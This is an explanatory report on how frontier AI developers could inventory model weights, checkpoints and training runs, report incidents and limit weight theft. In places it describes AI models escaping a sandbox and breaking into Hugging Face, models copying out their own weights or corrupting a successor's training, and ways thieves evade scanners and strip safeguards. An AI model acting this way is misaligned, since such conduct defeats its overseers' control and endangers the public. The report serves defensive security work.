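# Incident Reporting and Asset Inventories at Frontier AI Developers

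## What a frontier developer would have to count and report

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what they own exists only as computer files, including trained models and saved states from which training can resume. An asset inventory is a developer's record of those files and the computing jobs that made them. Incident reporting means telling an authority when something goes wrong, such as when a copy of a model leaves the company or a model does damage its operators did not intend. Warehouses already keep inventories and airlines already report incidents, but AI developers face an added difficulty because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so counting the files would not reveal the theft.

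The most important files hold the model's weights. Today's models are neural networks, which are layers of connected simple processing units, and a weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The result is a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

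### One model, from the first training job to release

Frontier companies publish little about how they train their models, so an openly documented model is easier to follow. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models, and the flagship has 375 billion parameters (in effect, weights). Training proceeded in stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training, from which engineers can resume training or make a working model. A training run is one continuous job, or a linked series of jobs, that produces or changes weights. Whether the flagship went through one run or several therefore depends partly on how the developer groups its jobs, and a developer has to decide that before it can count its runs.

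In the first stage, pre-training, developers teach an untrained network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. At a leading developer this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers rent those chips, so the files are also on another company's machines.

Hardware breaks often at that scale. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, which stopped 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Unexpected failures caused 419 of the stops. With regular checkpoints, each stop loses only the work since the last save.

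A checkpoint meant for resuming training holds both the weights and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight at each step. This state includes running averages of the optimiser's past signals. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that training can become unstable when it resumes without the optimiser state. Han and colleagues calculate that, under the usual method, the working weights of a model with Φ parameters take 2Φ bytes. The optimiser holds a more precise copy of the weights and two sets of running averages, at 4Φ bytes each, or 12Φ in total. A full checkpoint is therefore 14Φ bytes, seven times the size of the working weights.

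For 375 billion parameters, that comes to 5.25 terabytes for the snapshot, including 0.75 terabytes for the weights. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the weights, which fit on a portable drive.

A checkpoint is also split across several files and locations. Each chip saves its own piece, or shard. In the system that Han and colleagues built, each server keeps recent changes in its own memory and in that of a neighbour in the same rack, and complete snapshots go less often to remote storage. The software clears the copies in memory once the remote copy is safe. They tested this on 16 chips, with models of up to 40 billion parameters, so the details at a frontier developer will differ. But a frontier developer's checkpoints are probably also stored as many pieces in several places, which software creates and deletes automatically.

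Training a single model can also produce many saved states, or checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar and meaning, used 42 checkpoints from three stages of training one open model, OLMo 3. Some of those near the end of the first stage are only 1,000 steps apart. If the developer saved that often throughout the first stage, its 1.41 million steps would have produced about 1,400 checkpoints.

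Old checkpoints serve as backups but can also be used in later training, as the next step in *K2-Horizon* shows. For all but one of the models, the developers averaged the last few pre-training checkpoints and started mid-training from the result. Mid-training is an intermediate stage, which had four parts for two of the smaller models. The average is a complete set of weights that no training step produced, so a record that lists only the outputs of training jobs would miss it.

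Post-training then improves the model at chosen kinds of work, especially long tasks it does as an agent, using tools over many steps. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good attempts. The developer has to run the model during training to generate these attempts, so the machines that run it also hold the current weights. Attempts that involve writing and running programs normally take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop a program or a model from affecting anything outside it.

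The number of model versions grows at this stage, and an inventory of finished products would leave out the one with the fewest restraints. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that people inside AI companies may make or use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Anthropic kept such snapshots of its model Claude Mythos Preview and used one to test how much the model could help people write virology protocols.

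Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that collecting data, pre-training and post-training take many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. Its first remedy is "least privilege", which means giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. Experts disagree about how far to restrict access. For a study of how to protect weights from theft, RAND (2024), the American research institute, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better tools may resolve part of the disagreement, since most people who work with a model need its answers but don't need to read the weights file.

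Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, whether before or after its public release. It usually begins before any release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April.

Releasing a model adds serving copies, which are copies of the weights loaded on the machines that answer users' requests, often in several data centres at once. Customers of a closed model send and receive text but have no access to the weights. The staff who run the machines have more access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that monitoring how a model is used requires monitoring every running instance, so it suggests confining the weights to a small number of sites, such as the data centre that trained the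 model and perhaps a few others. If a developer instead makes the model "open-weight" by publishing the weights for anyone to download, there is no longer any point in guarding particular copies.

### Why one copy matters

Model weights are attractive to steal because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND quotes estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens with a finished model takes less than half a cent of computing. These figures are from 2024, and today's will be different. The thief also needs the architecture (the layout of the network), but many employees know it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

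A developer also cannot monitor how a stolen copy is used or ban the people using it. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explained the following month that Anthropic could find and ban the accounts partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees.

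Someone who steals the weights can also soon disable the model's other safeguards. Some are separate programs, such as a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, and the thief can run the model without them. Others are refusals trained into the weights. Those take some work to remove, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards, and holds that enough retraining can undo any safeguard of this kind. This evidence comes from models whose developers published the weights on purpose, but it also applies to stolen models because the thief has the same kind of file. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how an adversary could strip the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted model at scale.

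Researchers are looking for ways to make leaked weights unusable, such as encrypting the parameters so that a model runs only after an authorised decryption step. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated such methods on a model of frontier size. For now, a developer cannot recall a leaked copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

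A model can also do harm without being stolen, and before anyone outside the company uses it. Developers give internal models access that no customer gets, to training systems, security controls, private code and sometimes the weights of other models. Delaney and colleagues say that a model could corrupt the data or code that shapes its successor, or copy its own weights out of the company, and that an employee who holds a grudge or takes foreign money could use it for an attack. Some of this risk has already materialised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing a security test got out of what the company called "a highly isolated environment" and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

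Definitions of an "internal" model differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) looked at systems deployed within the company that develops them, and a common definition covers only systems available exclusively there. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out a model that is sold to the public but also writes training code or runs safety evaluations for its developer. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure. This task-based definition seems more useful for an inventory, because the danger comes from what the model has access to. It also requires more of the developer, which has to record what each copy is doing as well as where it is.

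### Sharing, reporting and responding

Suppose an engineer finds a mid-training checkpoint in a storage account that anyone with the link could open. The developer now has several jobs, which people tend to lump together as "reporting". *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, treats them separately. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

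Incident response comes first and means containing the problem and recovering from it in real time, mostly with the developer's own staff. They close the account and read the access logs to find out who opened what. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body that an event of a defined kind has occurred. The information flows one way, and a law usually requires the report. Information sharing is continuous, whether or not an incident has occurred, and runs in several directions. Here the developer might warn its competitors about the software setting that exposed the account. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

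Mixing these up causes practical problems. Companies share freely only if they trust that a candid remark will not bring a fine, so they will soon say less in a forum where discussions automatically trigger legal duties. A deadline that assumes the investigation is over will produce unreliable reports. And a law that requires companies to report does not give anyone the staff or skill to act on the reports.

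The exposed checkpoint may be a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, place near misses on a scale. A hazard is a flaw in a system, such as a carelessly chosen default setting. It becomes a situation once the flaw is exposed to the outside world, here when the account goes online. An incident is an event that results from this, either a near miss or a harm event. Their study excludes thefts and other security breaches, but the scale fits them well enough.

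Wei and Heim count near misses as full incidents, but note that as of July 2025 the field had no agreed definition of "incident". The Frontier Model Forum would leave many near misses to voluntary sharing instead of mandatory reporting, arguing that too many minor reports hide the serious ones. That concern is reasonable, though the Forum's own members would have to file the reports.

With weights, it is also hard to tell a near miss from a disaster, because the checkpoint stays in the account whether or not someone downloaded it. Only the access logs can show whether someone did, and only if the developer kept them and knew which account to check. RAND makes the related point about prevention that thorough security around the main copy achieves little if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

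A developer has to take inventory before it can report, because it cannot report the loss of a copy it did not know it had. Outsiders cannot judge a report they never see, and with internal models they may not know there is anything to ask about. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure helps even when nothing has gone wrong, because each statement a developer makes about its internal models gives others a record against which to check its later claims and conduct.

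## Keeping an inventory of weights and checkpoints

A weight inventory is a record of every copy of a developer's weights and checkpoints. Each entry gives the copy's location, its permitted use and its custodian, the person responsible for it. An engineer who finds a mid-training checkpoint in an open storage account can use the inventory to find out which model it belongs to, who put it there, whether anyone approved that and where the other copies are.

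Copies of weights that are missing from the inventory are a known route to theft. RAND explains that some are made on purpose, such as backups or a research team's working copy, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't secured them properly. Others are leftovers, such as old training checkpoints or a copy that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. RAND's examples involve other kinds of data. Attackers exploited backups of Uber's user databases that were stored in a less secure environment. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, because an access token gave access to more files than they had intended.

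### What the EU, the UK and NIST ask for

The EU now expects the most advanced developers to keep a record of this kind. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. For unreleased models, it calls for "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that store the parameters. It also calls for alerts when someone copies parameters to a device the company does not manage, and for a check at least every six months on which people and programs have access.

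Read literally, this registry lists storage locations but not the files in them, so a server with forty checkpoints would get one entry, the same as a server with one. The chapter's stated aim is broader, "accountability over all copies", which a developer could hardly achieve without an entry for each copy. The preamble gives a practical reason to start early: by the time a company notices a serious incident, the information that would explain it may be scattered or overwritten.

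The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is broader and less specific. It asks developers to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how those assets connect, and to have tools for tracking and authenticating them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Those controls already include keeping an inventory of system components. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of AI supplements to the catalogue, called "overlays", including one for AI developers.

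### From creation to deletion

The EU and UK codes do not prescribe a format for an entry, but established practice in software security supplies most of the parts.

Checkpoints have to be registered automatically, because a single stage of training can produce about 1,400 of them and nobody will enter that many by hand. The software that saves a checkpoint should also create its inventory entry, recording the time, the training run, the parent checkpoint and whether the files include the optimiser state. The run's purpose belongs in the run record. Programs that average, compress or convert weights also need to create entries for the files they produce.

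The entry then needs an identifier that does not depend on the file's name. A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number. A checkpoint may consist of thousands of shards, so the software hashes each shard, writes the results into a list called a manifest, and hashes the manifest. A change to any shard would change the manifest's hash, so that hash identifies the whole checkpoint.

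A hash shows that a file matches its inventory entry, but a saboteur who could edit the inventory could swap in a tampered model along with its hash. The training system can prevent this by signing the manifest with a private key that stays inside protected hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the manifest came from the training system and that nobody has altered it since. For the software around the weights, RAND recommends that the security team frequently compare the programs in use with a read-only, hashed reference copy. Hashes and signatures don't prevent copying, and a stolen copy passes both checks.

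The custodian should be a named person, so that someone is responsible for explaining anything odd that a scan finds. The location should include the data centre and the company that owns the machine. Permitted use matters most for variants with few restraints. For example, a "helpful-only" model that belongs on one isolated testing server is a problem if it is found on a server that also runs coding assistants for staff, even though the developer owns both machines and both may appear in an EU-style registry.

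The rules for moving a copy should be strict enough to stop the attackers the developer is trying to keep out. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| RAND level | Attackers the system should mostly stop | What the level adds for copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Logs of which account opened the weights, and when |
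| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storage on servers only; the developer prevents stray copies or regularly searches for them |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central locations; several people approve each new full copy |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, or special devices that run the model but cannot output its weights |

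At level 2, the developer may have many copies, provided it can find them. From level 3, employees can no longer make copies for themselves. Anyone who wants to duplicate a production model or equip a new data centre needs approval from several people each time, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Each approval covers a fixed number of copies. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights.

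A transfer request lists the source, the destination, the hash and the purpose. After the approvers sign it, the files are sent encrypted, and the destination computes the hash again. If the hashes match, the inventory records the new copy and closes the transfer. But if the model is being moved rather than copied, the transfer should stay open until someone deletes the original.

Deletion is harder to show because an ordinary delete command usually removes only the reference to a file, leaving the data on the disk until something overwrites them. Storage systems also keep their own replicas and snapshots. RAND mentions several companies that threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. A deletion record should therefore list every replica and backup, with a confirmation from each system. Even then, the developer has proved only that it destroyed the copies it knew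 about, since someone may have made an unlisted copy earlier.

### Checking the record against the machines

An inventory becomes inaccurate unless somebody checks it. Reconciliation means comparing the record with what is on the machines and explaining every difference. Accountants do this with cash, and nuclear plants do it with uranium. If a listed file is missing, usually someone deleted it carelessly, though someone may also have moved it. Finding a file that was never listed is more worrying, because nobody has been guarding it.

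A storage scan looks for weight and checkpoint files on servers, cloud accounts, backups and laptops by computing file hashes and comparing them with the inventory. It should also flag very large files and files in machine-learning formats, since an unregistered checkpoint has no hash on record to match. Scanning at this scale is practical for developers. If a developer keeps 100 checkpoints of 14 terabytes each, or 1.4 petabytes in all, one machine reading 1 gigabyte per second would need about 16 days to hash them, and 100 such machines would need about four hours.

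A scan for copies of the weights covers only the machines that the developer can search, and a thief will put the copy somewhere else. The evidence for that kind of copying is in the access logs, which should show the account, the machine and the amount of data each time a program reads the weights. The developer then matches each large read with an approved transfer or a known job, such as a nightly backup or a server loading a model when it starts up. If a large read has no such explanation, such as a full read at two in the morning by an account that normally fetches evaluation scores, someone should call the account's owner.

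Logs are useful here only if the thief cannot edit them. RAND's level 2 therefore calls for keeping them in a system that accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones. At level 4, the logs pass through a one-way hardware link to a separate network.

RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has reason to use, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens the copy. Many experts think such decoys are ineffective. A developer that does use them has to keep the list of decoys out of the main inventory, or an intruder who reads the inventory will know which files to avoid.

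The developer can test the whole process by hiding an unregistered checkpoint and timing how long its staff take to find it. Level 4 includes a similar test of the network, in which software next to the weights keeps trying to contact a server on the internet. Automated tests like this run on many secret government networks, and one expert told RAND that the tests reveal about 300 unintended communication events a year. Specialists designed those networks to be isolated, so a commercial developer should expect mistakes in its own map of where data can flow.

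### How long it takes to steal two terabytes

Model weights are large, which helps the defender. For a model with a trillion parameters, the weights take up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. A full training checkpoint, at about 14 bytes per parameter, takes up about 14 terabytes.

A thief who can send out 1 gigabyte per second can steal the 2 terabytes in about 33 minutes, probably before anyone has read the first alert. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 200 days. However, the thief could first round each weight to 4 bits, which shrinks the model to 0.5 terabytes and still leaves it performing decently. Stealing that copy under the same cap takes 50 days. RAND advises developers to assume 4-bit copies when they set their limits.

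| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights (2 TB) | 4-bit copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB per second | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 50 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's level 5) | 40 months | 10 months |
| 5% of the full weights a year (RAND's example for level 4) | 20 years | 5 years |

The level 5 limit looks looser than the level 4 limit because RAND set it as a fixed number of gigabytes, regardless of model size. A developer at level 5 would have to meet both limits.

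Even the 4-bit column may be optimistic. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for each token, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. It recommends treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is. On that assumption, stealing the model under the 10-gigabyte cap would take 20 days.

A cap also depends on regularly comparing logs with approved transfers. Slow copying over fifty days will show up in a monthly comparison, but a quarterly one could come too late. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025) describes limits that block unusual traffic out of the company's secure environment. Over time, the company expects to set the limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone notices. It called the controls "preliminary"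 at the time, but reported that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing it to work out how data flow out of its systems.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Part of the disagreement is probably about which machines the limit covers. A chatbot that writes 1,000 words a day to each of 10 million people sends out roughly 60 gigabytes a day, six times the cap in the example. A research cluster that sends out charts and test scores needs far less. A popular service could spread its traffic over many sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. But if twenty sites may each release 5% of the weights in a year, an attacker who had broken into every site could take all of the weights in that year.

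In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the strictest version of this idea. Their preliminary draft, from March, turns RAND's level 5 into detailed specifications, starting with the measures that take years to prepare. They work with a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft places systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Hardware caps the outgoing data, so the cap holds even if an attacker has taken control of the software undetected.

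Anything too large for the cap has to leave the enclave on encrypted physical media. This makes copies countable again, because guards can log drives in and out of a building. The restriction would also make it hard to train one model across several sites, which normally exchange huge amounts of data continuously. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by physical media as a speculative workaround and list the problem among their open questions. The scheme also assumes that the model is much bigger than its useful output. To keep the output small, they suggest removing the model's reasoning text from its answers before the answers leave the enclave.

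### Counting keys instead of files

Encryption is another way around the copying problem. It scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it, so a developer can concentrate on the keys.

1. When the training software saves a checkpoint, a key service creates a new key for it, and the software encrypts every shard with that key.
2. The service stores the checkpoint's key in encrypted form, under a master key that never leaves protected hardware.
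3. A machine that needs the model asks for the key. The service looks up the inventory entry and checks that this machine may use this checkpoint for this purpose.
4. If so, it releases the key for a limited time and logs the release.

If a developer encrypts its weights, a copy on a forgotten backup disk is useless to anyone without the key. Encryption also makes deletion easier to prove, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten ones. RAND's level 5 allows no recovery system for these keys, so a developer that loses one loses the data for good. Because a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, many developers will prefer to keep a spare key, which then has to go into the inventory too.

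Each copy of a checkpoint needs its own key if the number of keys is to equal the number of usable copies. If one key opens every copy, ten machines may hold that key while the service lists only one key. The developer can solve this by encrypting each approved copy separately for the hardware that will run it. Revoking a key, which means refusing to release it again, then disables one copy without affecting the others, provided the machine has kept neither the key nor the decrypted weights.

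That proviso is the weak point, because a machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder on that machine can copy them from memory. Under the EU's code, developers should decrypt weights only into temporary memory, so that no readable file is left on a disk, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip made for storing keys. Confidential computing goes further by making the weights readable only in a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. In the version RAND recommends, the sealed area creates the key and never releases it, and it runs only approved, signed code that returns nothing but the model's answer. The developer could then count chips instead of copies of the weights, since a thief cannot duplicate chips over a network.

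Chips do not fully support this yet. In 2024 RAND found that its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but the technology was not ready for production. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked putting it into practice fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's main processor, and that the makers of commercial chips do not claim their chips can withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

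Another drawback of keys is their size. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so a cap on outgoing data won't stop someone from stealing it. RAND notes that spies can sometimes read a computer's secrets from its power use or radio emissions, and that many experts consider this far too slow for stealing the weights themselves, though it can work for a key. A thief with the key still needs the 2 terabytes of encrypted files, which the cap does protect. A developer that leaves encrypted copies unguarded because nobody can read them without the key gives up that protection, so its inventory has to include both the keys and the encrypted copies.

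### What the developers disclose

The leading companies publicly describe many of these controls in general terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person and detailed logging for unreleased weights. Staff reach the parameters through rate-limited interfaces, and models run in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. The framework does not mention a registry of copies. This omission is weak evidence that OpenAI lacks one, because the list is explicitly incomplete and the document is a public summary of a longer framework for the EU.

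Anthropic said in 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls for its weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says that a compliance framework published in December 2025 also covers how it protects weights. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale, recommending security in line with level 2 for some dangerous capabilities and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research.

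These statements are useful mainly as a list of intentions. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's announcement leave out how many copies exist, how often staff reconcile the records and how many unexplained files they have found. Publishing some of this information would help an attacker, but an auditor could review it in private.

### Where the inventory breaks down

A scanner that uses hashes can recognise a renamed file, but not one whose contents have changed. It is easy to save the weights in another format or round them to 4 bits, and either produces a file with a new hash that runs nearly the same model. A better scanner would compare a sample of the numbers inside each large file with registered models. This can catch rounded copies, because rounding changes each number only slightly. A careful thief can still avoid detection by reordering the units within a layer in a way that leaves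 the model's behaviour unchanged, or by encrypting the file. An encrypted copy is a very large file of random-looking data, which is suspicious on a research server but ordinary on a backup system.

Fine-tuned derivatives cause problems even when no one intends harm. A researcher who retrains a model for an afternoon creates a new set of weights with most of the original's capabilities and possibly fewer restraints. If the training software registers the new weights with a link to the original, the developer can apply the original's restrictions automatically. Some fine-tuning methods save only a small file of adjustments. This file is harmless without the original model, but it still belongs in the inventory because it may remove the model's refusals.

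Copies at cloud partners are hard to track because the developer does not control the whole machine. The EU's registry covers "all devices and locations", including rented ones, but the developer cannot scan the provider's internal storage for replicas and has to rely on contracts and the provider's reports. RAND's level 3 requires machines that no other customer shares. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet level 4, though a specially arranged one might. Encryption helps more here than counting copies, since a replica the provider has forgotten is harmless if only the developer's hardware can decrypt it.

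Insiders can evade log reconciliation because their access to the weights is approved and looks normal. RAND proposes letting almost nobody read the weights directly. Researchers could use a small set of reviewed functions, run their own code on a server with a strict limit on output, or work freely in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. The functions need careful review because even one that returns a single weight per request could be called a trillion times to copy the model. Much of the existing software for debugging and for studying how models work gives full access to the weights, so researchers would have to replace it or use it in the isolated room.

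RAND's example of an output limit allows at most 50 accounts for approved researchers, each with a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. One researcher would need about 42 years to steal the 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model. All 50 conspiring, or one attacker controlling all 50 accounts, would need ten months. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, which is 20 gigabytes for this model. The quotas would then have to be much smaller, or most researchers would have to leave theirs unused.

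Companies do not always claim to stop the most capable insiders. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, the protections that the company activated in 2025 covered ordinary employees and corporate spies but not "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes that version. Anthropic has since updated the policy.

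The EU's code lists theft of the weights by the model itself among its insider threats, and calls for sandboxes to reduce the risk. For the inventory, this means AI agents need their own accounts. If an agent reads the weights through an engineer's account, the log will show that the engineer read them, and the engineer may be unable to explain why.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without moving any weight file, so an inventory will not reveal it. An attacker sends a large number of questions to the public version of a model and trains another model on the answers until it behaves much like the original. Attackers may also be able to work out the weights from a model's answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through the ordinary paid interface, but the experts RAND asked about extracting a whole model gave answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously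 infeasible". The defence against both is to monitor the questions users send. RAND recommends adding up suspicious activity across all users as well as for each one, because an attacker can spread the work over many accounts.

Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, the inventory is no longer useful for that model. Related unpublished versions still need entries, including earlier checkpoints, the helpful-only variant and the full checkpoint with its optimiser state.

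## Recording training runs and the computing power they use

A developer can also count the computing power that goes into its models. In one respect this is easier than counting weights, because a chip-hour (one chip working for one hour) can be used only once. If someone secretly trains a model on the company's machines, the chip-hours they use are not available for other work.

A run record describes one training run and lists the checkpoints it produced. The weight inventory, in turn, lists the run that produced each checkpoint. A checkpoint with no run record is therefore a sign of undeclared training.

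### What goes into a run record

Here is what the record of an invented reinforcement learning run might contain.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Better results on long programming tasks; may feed into the next public model |
| Accountable owner | One named research lead |
| Starting weights | Hash of a mid-training checkpoint; hash of the model that grades the attempts |
| Data | 400,000 programming tasks, with version number and hash |
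| Hardware | 20,000 chips in one data centre |
| Computing power | Expected: 3.5 × 10^24 operations in 10 days. Actual: 3.8 × 10^24 in 11 days |
| Tools and network access | Code sandbox and an internal store of software packages; no internet |
| Monitoring | A second model reads all reasoning and tool use; alerts go to the engineer on call |
| Outputs | 60 checkpoints, full transcripts, and 2 million attempts kept for training other models |
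| Who may stop it | The owner, the safety engineer on call, or the monitoring system by itself |

The owner should fill in most of this record before the run starts, because an estimate of computing power is useful as a check only if nobody could adjust it afterwards to fit the result.

A run can consist of many jobs. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, may log a new job each time training restarts after a failure. Meta's training of Llama 3 stopped so often that it could appear in such a log as hundreds of jobs, all of which belong under one run record.

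Besides producing checkpoints, a model in training may write data for other models or grade their work, so a fault in one run can spread to others. OpenAI wants developers to be able to find all such uses of a misaligned model (one that does not behave as its developer intended) and remove the effects, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. OpenAI also advises keeping the transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them before an investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The same guidelines call for testing the security of every service a model could reach during training, even an internal cache of web pages. The network field should therefore list internal services as well as internet access.

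### When a run crosses the legal line

California's law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. To estimate the total, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (utilisation) and the time in seconds. For 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days, that gives:

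100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. This run crosses the threshold about a day before it ends. At 38% utilisation, the same month of training comes to 0.98 × 10^26 and stays below the threshold, so the run record needs to include measured utilisation rather than a customary guess. It also needs to include the number format, because many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and applying the utilisation figure to the wrong top speed gives a result that is off by a factor of two.

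A second estimate starts from the model instead of the hardware. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17.3 trillion tokens, also needs about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. For a mixture of experts, the estimate includes only the parameters used for each token. If the hardware estimate is much higher than the model estimate, the chips did more work than the training needed. Often they were repeating steps lost in a crash, but they may also have been training something else.

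Neither method is exact. The European Commission accepts either one in its 2025 guidelines for developers and allows an error margin of 30%. With that margin, a developer whose best estimate is 1.04 × 10^26 could be well below or well above the threshold.

How the developer groups its work can matter more than any of this. The table uses the same 100,000 chips throughout. The reinforcement learning lasts 10 days at 20% utilisation, and I assume that three quarters of its operations are used to generate the model's attempts.

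| How the developer counts | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 30 days | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same work as two 15-day runs, each counted alone | 0.52 × 10^26 each | No |
| 26 days of pre-training, counted alone | 0.90 × 10^26 | No |
| 26 days of pre-training plus the reinforcement learning | 1.07 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, without the operations that generate attempts | 0.94 × 10^26 | No |

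California's law adds the computing power used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, which rules out the simplest ways of staying under the threshold. The EU's AI Act also adds up the stages before release, explicitly including the generation of synthetic training data. Computing power used to generate attempts that a model then learns from probably counts under both laws. To calculate the total correctly, the developer has to trace the starting weights of each run back to the first one, which is hard to do later if nobody recorded them.

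Total computing power is also a poor guide to what a run can do. The invented run in the first table uses less than 4% of the legal threshold, yet it gives a capable model a sandbox and tools. OpenAI's framework for legal compliance depends on computing thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not. A developer should likewise keep records for runs far below the legal threshold.

### Finding runs nobody declared

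To find undeclared runs, the developer compares the chip-hours it had with the chip-hours it can explain. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the accounts look like this:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 50.4 |
| Declared evaluations, data processing and internal use | 14.4 |
| Idle or under repair | 5.8 |
| Unexplained | 1.4 |
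| Total | 72.0 |

The unexplained part is 2% of the total, but it equals nearly 2,000 chips running all month. At 40% utilisation, they could do about 2 × 10^24 operations, more than six times what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but more than enough to retrain one and remove its refusals.

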